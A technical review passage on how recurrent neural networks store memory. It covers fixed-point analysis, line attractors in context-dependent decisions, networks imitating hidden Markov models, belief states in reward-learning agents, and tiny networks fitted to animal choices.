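The timing of the test matters because the player has memory. If the opponent is invisible from the first frame, the hidden state receives unfamiliar input at every step, and small disturbances can accumulate. It would be better to start with the ordinary game and make the opponent disappear or stop in the middle of a round, so that the hidden state is normal when the change begins. The player may still play correctly for a while using what it has stored, so the test should use interruptions of different lengths. Hiding the ball for the same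 lengths of time would provide a comparison. A player that stores the ball's path should cope with a short interruption of either kind.

A probe could then be used to test whether the hidden state stores the heights of both the ball and the opponent's paddle, but only in games with a stationary opponent. In ordinary games, a probe could predict the ball's height with an error of about 1% of the variance even if the network stored only the opponent's height.

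To test whether the actions depend on the stored height, one could record hidden states from two rounds in which the ball and the player's paddle are in the same positions and the ball is moving the same way, but the opponent has stopped at different heights. Copying the second round's hidden state into the first, while leaving the screen unchanged, would replace what the network remembers about the opponent. If the player's paddle then moved towards the height where the opponent had stopped in the second round, the network's memory would include the shortcut and its actions would depend on it.

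## Networks that weigh noisy evidence before a choice

Copying a hidden state from one game into another can show that a player's actions depend on its memory, but it doesn't explain how the network reached that state or what keeps it there. Neuroscientists have studied these questions in recurrent networks trained on simpler tasks, where an animal or a network has to add up unreliable evidence before it chooses. They treat the network as a dynamical system, tracking how its hidden state changes over time and looking for points where it stops changing.

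### Judging motion or colour

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two macaque monkeys, A and F, to judge either the main direction of motion or the main colour of a display of moving red and green dots. A cue told the monkey which to judge, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could require opposite answers depending on the cue. The strength of the motion and colour signals varied from trial to trial, and both monkeys mostly followed the relevant signal and ignored the other.

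Mante and colleagues recorded activity in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in choosing eye movements. They analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that each combined several neurons. A typical neuron responded to a mixture of the motion, colour, context and coming choice, so they looked for directions in the activity of the whole population and found one for each of these four variables.

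The recordings showed that irrelevant motion evidence reached the prefrontal cortex, contrary to a common hypothesis that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before that point. Strong irrelevant motion moved the activity further along the motion direction than relevant motion of intermediate strength did, yet it had almost no effect on the choice. The colour signal behaved in the same way in monkey A. In monkey F, it overlapped so much with the choice signal that Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject early filtering of colour.

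The directions for motion, colour and choice also stayed nearly the same in both contexts. To explain how the same input could lead to a choice in one context and not in the other, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on an equivalent task. At each step it received a noisy number for the motion, another for the colour, and two constant inputs that indicated the context. It had to output +1 or −1 at the end, and training did not specify how to reach that output. The context inputs did not change the strength of the evidence, so any selection between motion and colour had to happen inside the network.

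The trained network's activity moved much like the monkeys', but its motion and colour signals lasted as long as the input did, whereas the monkeys' signals faded before the dots disappeared.

### Searching for states that hardly change

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, had developed a method for explaining such a network. It searches for the network's fixed points while the input is held constant. For a network that runs in steps, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

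$$q(h) = \tfrac12 \big| F(h, x) - h \big|^2,$$

where $F$ is the update and $x$ the constant input. The difference $F(h,x) - h$ is the distance the state would move in one step, so $q$ is zero exactly at a fixed point. A small value that isn't zero indicates a slow point, where the state drifts so little that it is almost at rest during a trial. Sussillo and Barak start the search many times, from states that the network visited while doing its task.

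Running the network until it settles would miss some of these points. The one-bit unit described earlier has fixed points at 0 and at about −0.96 and 0.96. The unit rises to 0.96 when it starts at 0.3, but minimising $q$ from 0.3 leads to 0, which separates the values the unit will store as positive from those it will store as negative.

The next step is to find out what happens near each point. If $\delta_t$ is a small displacement from a fixed point, then

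$$\delta_t \approx J\, \delta_{t-1},$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each unit's new value changes with each unit's old value. Along certain directions, the eigenvectors of $J$, the update only multiplies the displacement by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. After $t$ steps the displacement is $\lambda^t$ times its original size. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it takes $-1/\ln\lambda$ steps to fall to about 37%, which is called the decay time.

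| Eigenvalue | Decay time | Share left after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 steps | about one billionth |
| 0.99 | about 100 steps | 74% |
| 1 | no decay | 100% |
| 1.05 | grows | 432% |

At 0.96, the one-bit unit's eigenvalue is 0.58, the shrinking factor given earlier. At 0, the dividing point, it is 1.5, so small disturbances grow. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which make the state rotate around the fixed point as it approaches or leaves it.

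Sussillo and Barak tested the method on a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three bits, each set by brief pulses of +1 or −1. Searching from 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The network's state approaches a saddle along most directions and leaves it along the unstable one, towards either of two memories. The last two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious function.

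To test whether the network uses the saddles, the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse that should flip one bit. After weak pulses, the state moved towards a saddle and then fell back. Stronger pulses brought it closer to the saddle, until it crossed to the other memory. This is good evidence that the saddle separates those two memories in the working network. An eight-state machine of the kind extracted from Atari players would include the same memories, but it wouldn't show how strong a pulse has to be to change one.

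### A line that stores a running total

Evidence about the dots comes in varying amounts, so adding it up takes more than eight separate stable fixed points. In the network of Mante and colleagues, the search found many fixed points arranged approximately in a line, with a separate line for each context. At each point, a displacement along the line barely changed over time, while a displacement in any other direction quickly decayed. This arrangement is called a line attractor. Relevant evidence moves the state along the line towards the end that represents the choice it supports. If the evidence stops, the state stays where it is, so its position stores the total so far. A stable fixed point at each end represents a completed choice.

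The benefit of a running total is easy to calculate. Suppose each step supplies a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and variance 1, and the task is to say whether the mean is positive. One number gives the right answer 58% of the time. The sum of 30 numbers, which contains everything in them that is relevant to the answer, gives it 86% of the time. A memory that multiplies its old total by $\lambda$ before adding each new number has accuracy

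$$\Phi\!\left(0.2\,\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{29}\lambda^k}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{29}\lambda^{2k}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\lambda = 0.5$ this is 64%, and with $\lambda = 0.99$ it is again 86%, less than a tenth of a percentage point below the perfect sum. Training on a task this short therefore gives a network hardly any reason to make the eigenvalue exactly 1, and its choices would not reveal whether it had.

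Trained networks seem only to approximate a continuous set of fixed points. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to report the average of the last two pulses, which requires storing two numbers. Their search found two true fixed points and a sheet of slow points, where the network's state changes very little. They ran the network from these slow points for 1,000 simulated seconds to see the drift, while an ordinary trial lasted about 30 seconds. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) describes a varied set of networks trained to remember an angle, all of which had a surface of slowly changing states.

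The line also depends on how noisy the training is. Mante and colleagues trained another network on strong evidence only, with no internal noise, so it did not need to add up evidence for long. This network had a saddle instead of a line, and even a little evidence moved the state to one of the two choices.

### How context selects the evidence

Motion and colour evidence both push the trained network's state partly along the line, regardless of which is relevant. Mante and colleagues showed this by starting the network at a fixed point and giving it a brief pulse of motion or colour. A motion pulse at first moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. As the state then settled back onto the line, it moved further along it in the motion context but went back to where it started in the colour context.

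Two numbers are enough to reproduce this. Let $a$ be the position along the line and $b$ the distance from it, with the update

$$a_t = a_{t-1} + k\, b_{t-1}, \qquad b_t = \tfrac12 b_{t-1}.$$

Every state with $b = 0$ is a fixed point, so these states form a line. A pulse that adds $i_a$ to $a$ and $i_b$ to $b$ eventually moves the state along the line by

$$i_a + k\, i_b\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots\right) = i_a + 2k\, i_b.$$

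Let a motion pulse add $(1, 1)$ and a colour pulse add $(1, -1)$. Each immediately moves the state by 1 along the line. In the motion context, $k$ is $\tfrac12$. After a motion pulse, $a$ goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and finally 2, while after a colour pulse it goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and finally 0. In the colour context, $k$ is $-\tfrac12$, and the two pulses swap results.

The final movement is $s \cdot i$, the product of the pulse and the vector $s = (1, 2k)$, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. In their network, it was strongly aligned with the relevant input and perpendicular to the irrelevant one. The selection vector depends on the weights, which stay the same, and on the fixed point around which one linearises. The context input moves the network to a different region of hidden states. Since a tanh unit responds less to a given change when it is near −1 or 1 than when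 it is near 0, the same weights produce a different $J$ there.

This mechanism also shows why decoding alone can mislead. Just after a pulse, a probe would detect the irrelevant evidence in the hidden state, even along the direction that encodes the choice, but a few steps later that evidence no longer affects the choice.

### Many units in a few dimensions

The explanation needs only four numbers at each moment: the position along the line, the current motion evidence, the current colour evidence and the context. The network has many more units, but displacements in most directions of the hidden-state space shrink quickly. In a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5, only about a thousandth of a displacement remains after ten steps. Information lasts long enough to affect the choice only if it lies in the few directions with eigenvalues near 1 or if the input supplies it again.

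Sussillo and Barak tested such a description by running it in place of their averaging network. At each moment, they used the linear approximation around the nearest slow point. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing a new pulse and 0.074 for moving the previous pulse into the place of the older one. The linear approximations thus account for most of what the network does.

Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks, and they leave open whether the method would work on harder ones. A network that plays Pong would be a difficult case because the method searches for fixed points, which are defined only for a constant input, and the network's input changes at every step.

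### Whether trained networks agree

An explanation of one network is more useful if other networks trained on the same task work the same way. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks: storing three bits, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy inputs according to context. They varied the architecture (including simple networks, GRUs and LSTMs), activation function, number of units, regularisation and random starting weights.

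They first compared the hidden states of different networks after allowing for linear transformations, a common way to compare networks with each other or with brains. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function. In one example, a trained tanh network correlated better with untrained networks than with a trained network that had a different activation function. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that two networks solve a task in the same way.

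The layouts of the fixed points were much more alike across architectures. For the three-bit task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew each network as a graph with its fixed points as nodes. They started each network 100 times from states just beside each point and recorded where the state went. The graphs were very similar for all architectures. In the context task, all architectures had an approximate line of fixed points. The simple network stored the total along one direction, while the GRUs and LSTMs had many more eigenvalues near 1 and spread the total over several directions.

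The results of this work are less sweeping than the summary in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* that networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions. The graph comparison left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points (fewer than 10%), and the layout of the line in the context task still varied with the activation function.

Later work found clearer exceptions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) presents networks that integrate evidence without the nearly neutral direction found at the fixed points of a standard solution. It also presents networks that hold discrete memories without stable fixed points. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task with the same objective developed different internal structures depending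 on their starting weights. Ordinary training may favour one solution even when the task does not require it.

### Different mechanisms in different rats

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, whose authors include Mante and Sussillo, worked out which solutions the context task allows. A pulse of evidence $i$ moves the state along the line by $s \cdot i$, and this must be larger when the evidence is relevant. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two contexts and a bar for the average over them. Then

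$$\Delta(s \cdot i) = \bar s \cdot \Delta i + \Delta s \cdot \bar i.$$

So context can change the network's own update, through $s$, or the input, through $i$. A change in the input can point along the line or across it. The table shows, for the two-number example, how a pulse moves the state along the line under each mechanism. When only the input changes, $k$ stays at $\tfrac12$.

| What context changes | Relevant pulse, at once → finally | Irrelevant pulse, at once → finally |
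|---|---|---|
| The update | 1 → 2 | 1 → 0 |
| The input, across the line | 1 → 2 | 1 → 0 |
| The input, along the line | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 |

Mante and colleagues concluded in 2013 that their network changed its update. Pagan and colleagues point out that this analysis used a form of linearisation that could not have revealed a changing input in networks of that type. They repeated the analysis with a form that could, and trained 1,000 new networks. Most still relied mainly on changing the update, so the original conclusion about trained networks held.

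The evidence that this explanation also applies to brains is weaker. Using the equation above, Pagan and colleagues built networks that solved the task with any chosen mixture of mechanisms. These networks all made similar choices, and their average activity resembled the recordings from animals. The resemblance between the trained network and the monkeys therefore could not establish that they shared a mechanism. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) also found that a model in which context changed the update fitted the monkey recordings as well as one in which context slightly changed the inputs.

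To distinguish some of the mechanisms in animals, Pagan and colleagues trained rats on a version of the task with sounds. For 1.3 seconds, a rat heard randomly timed pulses from the left or right, each high or low in pitch, and had to judge either which side or which pitch was more frequent. The researchers knew when each pulse occurred, so they could estimate the neural response to it. The difference between responses to relevant and irrelevant pulses appears immediately if context changes the input along the line, but builds up gradually with either of the other mechanisms.

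Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons in seven rats. How quickly the difference appeared varied between rats, and even between location and pitch in the same rat, although all the rats performed well. The theory also predicts that if the difference takes time to build up, a pulse just before the choice will count almost as much when irrelevant as when relevant, while context will matter more for earlier pulses. The neural and behavioural measures were correlated as predicted ($r = -0.73$ across the seven rats and two kinds of evidence), even though the researchers calculated them from different pulses.

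The correlation is good evidence that the variation between rats is not just noise in the recordings. It doesn't identify each rat's full mechanism, because the mechanisms in the first two rows of the table produce the same movement along the line. The analysis also assumes that there is a line attractor. Choice-related activity followed a nearly straight path while the sounds lasted, which is consistent with one. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, had likewise found an early phase of linear accumulation in the prefrontal cortex, followed by a phase of rotating activity.

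### Random switching without a stable point for each state

In all these tasks, the memory should stay constant when no evidence arrives. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, instead trained networks that had to keep changing at random. A hidden Markov model is always in one of a few states, emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the state, and moves between states at random. Their simplest model has two states. One emits symbol 1 with probability 0.99, the other emits symbol 3 with probability 0.99, and both otherwise emit symbol 2. The model switches states with probability 0.05 at each step, so it stays in a state for 20 steps on average.

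The network received only random noise as input and was trained to produce sequences with the same statistics as the model's. No single sequence is correct, so training compared batches of sequences from the network with batches from the model. The detailed analyses concern simple recurrent networks with 150 units and 100 noise inputs at each step. The units use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

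With the noise switched off, every network settled to a single fixed point. With the noise on, the hidden state circulated around a closed path. In the two-state case, this path had two slow regions, one for each of the common symbols, and the state moved quickly between them. This differs from what the three-bit task might suggest, which is two stable fixed points, with the noise occasionally knocking the state from one to the other.

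Switching off the noise matters this much because noise that averages zero still raises the average output of a ReLU unit. A unit whose total input is 0 outputs 0. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added, the unit outputs about 0.4 on average, because a ReLU passes positive inputs and sets negative ones to 0. The noise thus pushes the state outwards, while the recurrent weights pull it back. A fixed-point search at zero input describes a condition that never occurs during the task, and Torre and colleagues say that linearising around the fixed point offered little insight.

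They instead started many short runs from the same hidden state with different noise. In the slow regions, the runs spread apart, and some left while others stayed. Once a run had begun to cross, new noise made little difference and the run continued to the other side. They call the area between a slow region and a crossing a "kick-zone", where a small push could start the switch.

In the two-state network, six units start the switches, three for each direction. These "kick neurons" are silent in the slow regions because their total inputs are well below zero. In the kick-zone, the total comes close to zero, so a little noise can activate them, and the three units for one direction then excite one another. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 units, accumulate the noise over several steps. Each larger group excites one set of kick neurons and inhibits the other.

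Torre and colleagues tested this circuit by intervening on it and comparing runs with the same starting state and noise. Silencing the kick neurons kept the network in its current slow region, as did removing the noise input to the larger group that drives them. Equivalent changes to units outside those groups did not stop the switching. Doubling the activity of the kick neurons made the state overshoot the opposite region.

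This is strong evidence that the two-state network needs those few units to switch. Silencing them is also less artificial than many interventions, because they are already silent for most of the network's time in a slow region. Torre and colleagues found similar circuits in networks trained on larger models, including one with four states in a ring, where several circulating paths connected different pairs of slow regions.

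The slow regions do not always correspond to the states of the model being imitated. Torre and colleagues also trained networks on models with three, four or five states in a row, whose symbol probabilities change gradually from one end to the other. These networks produced the intermediate probabilities by changing how the output weights line up with the circulating path, without adding a slow region for each extra state. Counting the slow regions would therefore underestimate the number of states in the model, even though the network reproduces its statistics.

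## Agents that must infer a hidden rule or state

The networks that Torre and colleagues trained to imitate hidden Markov models produced random switches themselves. An agent often has to do the reverse and infer from its observations the current state of a world that switches without notice. In simple tasks of this kind, researchers can calculate the best possible inference and then look for it in a trained network's memory.

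### Why the belief state is enough

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the past that lets an agent act as well as it could with the whole past. The belief state has this property. Write $b(i)$ for the probability that the environment is in state $i$, $R(i,a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$ in that state, $T(j \mid i,a)$ for the probability of then moving to state $j$, and $O(o \mid j)$ for the probability of observing $o$ there. The expected reward of an action and the probability of the next observation are

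$$E[r] = \sum_i b(i)\,R(i,a), \qquad P(o) = \sum_j O(o \mid j)\sum_i T(j \mid i,a)\,b(i).$$

Once the agent has acted and observed $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(j) = \frac{O(o \mid j)\sum_i T(j \mid i,a)\,b(i)}{P(o)}.$$

All three formulas depend on the past only through $b$. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same expected reward for every action, the same chance of every observation, and the same new belief after each observation. The same holds at every later step, so an agent gains nothing by acting differently after the two histories. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* traces this result to a 1965 paper by Åström.

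The new belief depends on the old belief, the last action and the new observation, much as a recurrent network's new hidden state depends on the old one and the current input. Given this similarity, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) ask in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* whether a network could learn something like a belief state without being trained to do so. They also see drawbacks in the belief state, because calculating it requires the probabilities $T$ and $O$, which an agent may not know, and because it includes a probability for every state, even those that make no difference to the task.

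The complete history is also a sufficient statistic, and so is any invertible transformation of the belief state. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it merges as many histories as possible without losing information the agent needs.

### A reversal task worked through

Suppose one of two options, A and B, pays a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. After each choice, there is a 0.1 chance that these probabilities swap. The player sees only whether the chosen option paid. The belief state then needs only one number, the probability $b$ that A is currently the better option.

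If the player chooses A and receives a reward, the belief becomes

$$b^+ = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)}.$$

If A doesn't pay, 0.8 and 0.2 change places in the formula. The possible swap then gives

$$b_{\text{next}} = 0.9\,b^+ + 0.1\,(1-b^+).$$

The table follows a player who starts with no information and chooses A three times.

| Result of choosing A | Belief before | After the result | After the possible swap |
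|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Reward | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| No reward | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The player's confidence is limited because the options may swap. However many times in a row A gives a reward, $b$ never exceeds about 0.87 at the next choice. A perfect running total, like the one a line attractor stores, would keep growing, so a player relying on it would respond too slowly when the options did swap.

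In this task, a reward from A is exactly as informative as no reward from B, so the player learns equally much from either option and should choose the one more likely to be better. That choice depends only on whether $b$ is above 0.5, but the memory must store more than this one bit because future updates depend on more than the current choice. After a single reward from A, a failure to pay lowers $b$ from 0.74 to 0.43, and the player should switch to B. After two rewards, a failure lowers it from 0.84 to 0.55, and the player should stay with A.

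Counting rewards would not be enough either, because the order of rewards and failures affects $b$. Two rewards followed by a failure leave $b$ at 0.55, while a failure followed by two rewards leaves it at 0.77.

### Agents trained on many related tasks

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) looked for sufficient statistics in recurrent networks that had learned to adapt to new tasks. In meta-training, each episode draws a new task at random from a family, such as predicting the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network can adapt to a new coin only through its hidden state. Earlier theorists had argued that full meta-training must produce a Bayes-optimal agent, one that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and makes the choice with the highest expected reward.

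They used 14 tasks whose optimal solutions they could calculate. Ten involved predicting the next observation. In the other four, the agent repeatedly chose between two options with unknown but fixed payoffs. The coin task shows what the optimal agent has to store. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the optimal probability of heads after $n_H$ heads and $n_T$ tails is

$$\frac{n_H + 1}{n_H + n_T + 2}.$$

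After heads, tails, heads, this is 3/5. The two counts are a sufficient statistic because the coin never changes, unlike the options in the reversal task.

Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task on 20-step episodes and tested them on 500 episodes. Each network had an LSTM layer, with 32 units for prediction tasks and 256 for choice tasks. For prediction, they compared the network's probabilities with the optimal ones at each step using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They describe the trained networks' behaviour as virtually indistinguishable from optimal, and it remained so in the examples they show of 30-step episodes.

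The evidence is a little weaker for the choice tasks. Several policies can be optimal in these tasks, so the researchers compared average rewards instead of action probabilities, but two players can earn the same average reward while choosing differently.

To compare internal structure, they borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if some map $\phi$ from the imitated machine's states to its own preserves both the transitions and the outputs. They gave the network and the optimal agent the same inputs, recorded the states of both, and trained a small network to serve as $\phi$. They then measured how far the mapped states were from the true ones and how much the outputs changed when computed from the mapped states. They did this in both directions.

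The optimal agent simulated the trained networks well, but the networks did not always simulate the optimal agent accurately. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks' statistics are sufficient but not minimal. The sequences "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads" give the optimal agent the same counts and so the same state, while a network may reach a different state after each. A map can send both network states to the one optimal state, but it can't send that optimal state back to both.

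This explanation is plausible, since training does not reward a network for forgetting the order of the tosses. But the method could also have contributed to the errors. To place an optimal state in a network, the researchers set the hidden state along only the two to four directions in which it varied most and held the other directions at their averages. The trained networks' outputs might have depended on variation in some of those other directions, which this procedure removed.

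In the choice tasks, the mapping from hidden states to optimal states is weak evidence of learning, because the states of untrained networks often mapped about as well as those of trained ones. This is probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state. A few directions contained 88–97% of the variance in the trained hidden states, but this means little because the figure was 93–98% before training. The matching outputs are better evidence, but they concern only one state at a time. The researchers did not test whether a network that continued from an implanted state would keep updating the corresponding belief correctly.

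The optimal agent in this comparison maximizes only expected reward. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such an agent is indifferent to risk and acts in unfamiliar situations as if it knew how uncertain they were. Changes to meta-training produced agents sensitive to both risk and unfamiliarity. A risk-sensitive agent may need to remember more than the belief state. For example, an agent whose goal is to finish with at least ten rewards has to remember how many it already has.

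### Networks trained only to predict reward

Hennig and colleagues trained networks to predict future reward, which does not obviously require a full belief state. They took their tasks from experiments in which mice smelled an odour and then received a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The drink always came in Task 1, but in Task 2 it did not come on 10% of trials, and no signal marked those trials. The mouse therefore could not be sure whether it was still waiting for a drink or already waiting for the next odour.

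In Task 2, the longer a drink is missing, the stronger the evidence that the trial has none. Counting only this evidence, the probability of no drink rises from 10% to $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5)$, or 18%, by the time half of all drinks would normally have arrived, and to 53% by the time nine tenths would have.

The networks were GRUs with 50 units, and Hennig and colleagues trained 12 for each task. Each network produced a single number $\hat V_t$, its estimate of discounted future reward. Training reduced the square of the prediction error

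$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat V_t,$$

which is zero on average when the estimates are correct. The belief state for these tasks had 25 numbers, one for each possible combination of what the animal is waiting for and for how long. The networks never received it, but their prediction errors became nearly identical to those of a model that calculated the belief state exactly.

A linear probe also recovered more of the belief state after training, explaining 61% of the variance in Task 1, up from 38%, and 67% in Task 2, up from 41%. Training the networks to predict one number therefore led their hidden state to encode more about the other 25.

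Trained and untrained networks differed more clearly in how their hidden state changed. The calculated belief returns to its resting value, "waiting for an odour", about 10 steps of 0.2 seconds after a drink and, in Task 2, about 15 steps after an odour with no drink. Hennig and colleagues started each network at its fixed point, gave it one odour or one drink, and counted the steps until it returned. Every trained network took longer after an odour than after a drink, as the belief does. Every Task 1 network also took longer to return after an odour than any Task 2 network did, which is consistent with Task 1 never requiring networks to recover from a missing drink.

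Hennig and colleagues then froze randomly initialised networks and trained only the layer that reads out the value. With suitable starting weights, these networks predicted value nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and a probe could also recover the belief state from them. But the best of them took around 200 steps to return to rest after an odour, and just as long after a drink, a difference from the fully trained networks that a probe would have missed.

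In another task, drinks were small or large in blocks of five trials, and the network had to infer the current block from the drinks it had received. Between trials, the hidden state settled in one of two places, depending on the block. If left long enough without input, it drifted from either place to a single fixed point, but the two places stayed distinct for at least as long as the longest interval in training. The memory was therefore temporary but long enough for the task, as with the slow points of Sussillo and Barak.

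Networks with only two units predicted value accurately in Task 2, but the linear probe recovered much less of the belief state from them. Hennig and colleagues conclude that a network can predict value without a belief-like memory. Their result shows only that the belief state need not be linearly readable from the network's memory. The two units may still have held the information, because the last event (odour or drink) and the time since then completely determine the 25 probabilities in this task, and two units could in principle store both facts. No weighted sum of two units could reproduce all 25 probabilities, so a nonlinear probe would be a fairer test for small networks.

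### Networks small enough to plot

If a network has only one or two units, a researcher can plot its whole update instead of probing it. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted GRUs of this size to the choices of individual animals and people. Each network receives the last action, its outcome and the reward, and predicts the subject's next choice.

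For a one-unit network with two options, they plotted the preference

$$L_t = \ln\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}$$

on the horizontal axis and its change, $L_{t+1} - L_t$, on the vertical axis. Each combination of action and reward gives one curve. A curve crosses zero where repeating the same experience would no longer change the preference.

These curves can distinguish a Bayesian player from one that learns a value for each option. In the reversal task, the Bayesian player treats a failure of A exactly like a reward from B, so both experiences produce the same curve, and repeated failures of A lead to a strong preference for B. A value learner lowers only its estimate of A, and after enough failures it becomes indifferent between A and B.

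Ji-An and colleagues used data from two monkeys playing a similar game, with reward probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 that swapped once in each block of 80 trials. The curves of a one-unit network fitted to one monkey looked more like those of a value learner, because failures moved the preference towards indifference. The curves also differed from those of the standard models; for instance, the learning rate depended on how strong the preference already was.

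In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices, the value of the chosen option moved towards the value of the other option after a failure, rather than towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to an ordinary learning model, the model predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did. This is a good check on the interpretation because it tests the rule outside the network where it was found.

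In a two-stage task for rats and mice, each action usually led to its own second state but sometimes to the other one, and either state could give a reward. If an action leads to its less usual state and a reward follows, an animal that understands the task should favour the other action, which usually leads to that state. Several animals instead became indifferent between the actions, a pattern that none of the standard models show. The effect was stronger in animals that performed the task better ($\rho = 0.62$).

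Tiny networks predicted choices in the animal datasets more accurately than over 30 standard models, including ideal Bayesian ones. One or two units were enough for most animals in the simpler tasks, while a harder version needed up to four. A network with a given number of units also beat every standard model with the same number of changing variables. That comparison somewhat favours the networks, because those with one or two units have 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while the standard models have 2 to 10. Ji-An and colleagues guarded against overfitting by scoring every model on trials not used to fit it, and they acknowledge that some improvements were small.

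The extra parameters require more data, between 500 and 3,000 trials per subject, but people in such studies typically complete only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained one large "teacher" network on all human participants, then trained a small "student" network for each person to match the teacher's probabilities. For one representative mouse, this method reduced the trials needed to beat the best standard model from 3,000 to 350. Students with 5 to 20 units predicted human choices best, though those with two to four units still outperformed standard models of the same size. According to the student networks, a reward for one option in a four-option game sometimes lowered a person's preference for the others.

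Researchers can also study a student in place of a large network. Like the controllers of Hudák and colleagues, however, the student may work differently inside. It learns only from the situations in its training data, and intervening on it does not test the large network.

A small stand-in for a larger network could hide some of what the larger network stores, as a result from Ji-An and colleagues shows. They plotted the preferences of a larger network that had learned the two-stage task by maximising reward. The plot resembled that of a Bayesian agent, whereas earlier work had interpreted the behaviour of such networks as planning with a learned model of the task. But the same preference, followed by the same experience, led to slightly different changes in preference depending on what had happened earlier. The network therefore retained details of its history that the belief state would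 have discarded, which fits the suggestion by Mikulik and colleagues that trained networks store more than the minimum. A one-unit student could not reproduce this effect because its preference and its memory are effectively the same number, so a given experience always changes a given preference in the same way.

### Does the memory track the gradient of the value?

*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (May 2026) proposes that the memory of a policy for continuous control tracks what control theorists call the co-state, a narrower quantity than a belief. The co-state is the gradient $\lambda = \nabla_x V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the expected future cost when the system is in state $x$. It measures how much that cost would change if the state shifted slightly.

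The gradient matters because it determines the best action. Take a system with one control $u$, which changes the state at the rate $g(x)u$ and costs $\tfrac12 R u^2$. The best action minimises

$$\tfrac12 R u^2 + \lambda^\top g(x)\,u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = -\frac{g(x)^\top\lambda}{R}.$$

If $g$ is constant, the action depends on the state only through $\lambda$.

This account and the belief account are hard to separate in the simplest setting, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. There the optimal policy uses the gradient $\lambda = P\hat x$, where $\hat x$ is the best estimate of the state and $P$ is a fixed matrix. If $P$ is invertible, a linear probe that can recover the estimate can also recover the gradient. The paper describes the accounts as "nested rather than opposed", since the gradient is one part of what the belief determines.

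To separate them, the paper uses a nonlinear system, the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a nerve cell's electrical activity. The policy observed only the voltage and had to stop the cell from oscillating. The researchers calculated the true gradient along 500 optimal runs and fitted a linear probe from the hidden state to the gradient. A linear probe from the true state explained 87.0% of the gradient's variance. According to the paper, a memory that only tracked the state could do no better, even if it tracked the state perfectly.

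The table gives the share of variance that each network's hidden state explained, first when the network learned from reward alone and then when training also included a term that pushed the hidden state towards an estimate of the gradient. MinGRU and minLSTM are simplified gated networks, the LRU is a linear recurrent unit, and S6 is the state-space layer used in Mamba.

| Network | Reward alone | With the added term |
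|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | 0.932 |
| GRU | 0.870 | 0.950 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| minLSTM | 0.864 | 0.920 |
| LRU | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| S6 | 0.909 | 0.920 |

Among the policies that learned from reward alone, only S6 clearly exceeded the ceiling after adjustment for the states each policy visited. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that recurrent policies generally learn to store the gradient. Researchers can train a network to store it, as the higher figures in the last column show. This training also raised the average return of the LSTM, GRU and S6 policies that the paper tested on two simulated humanoid robots.

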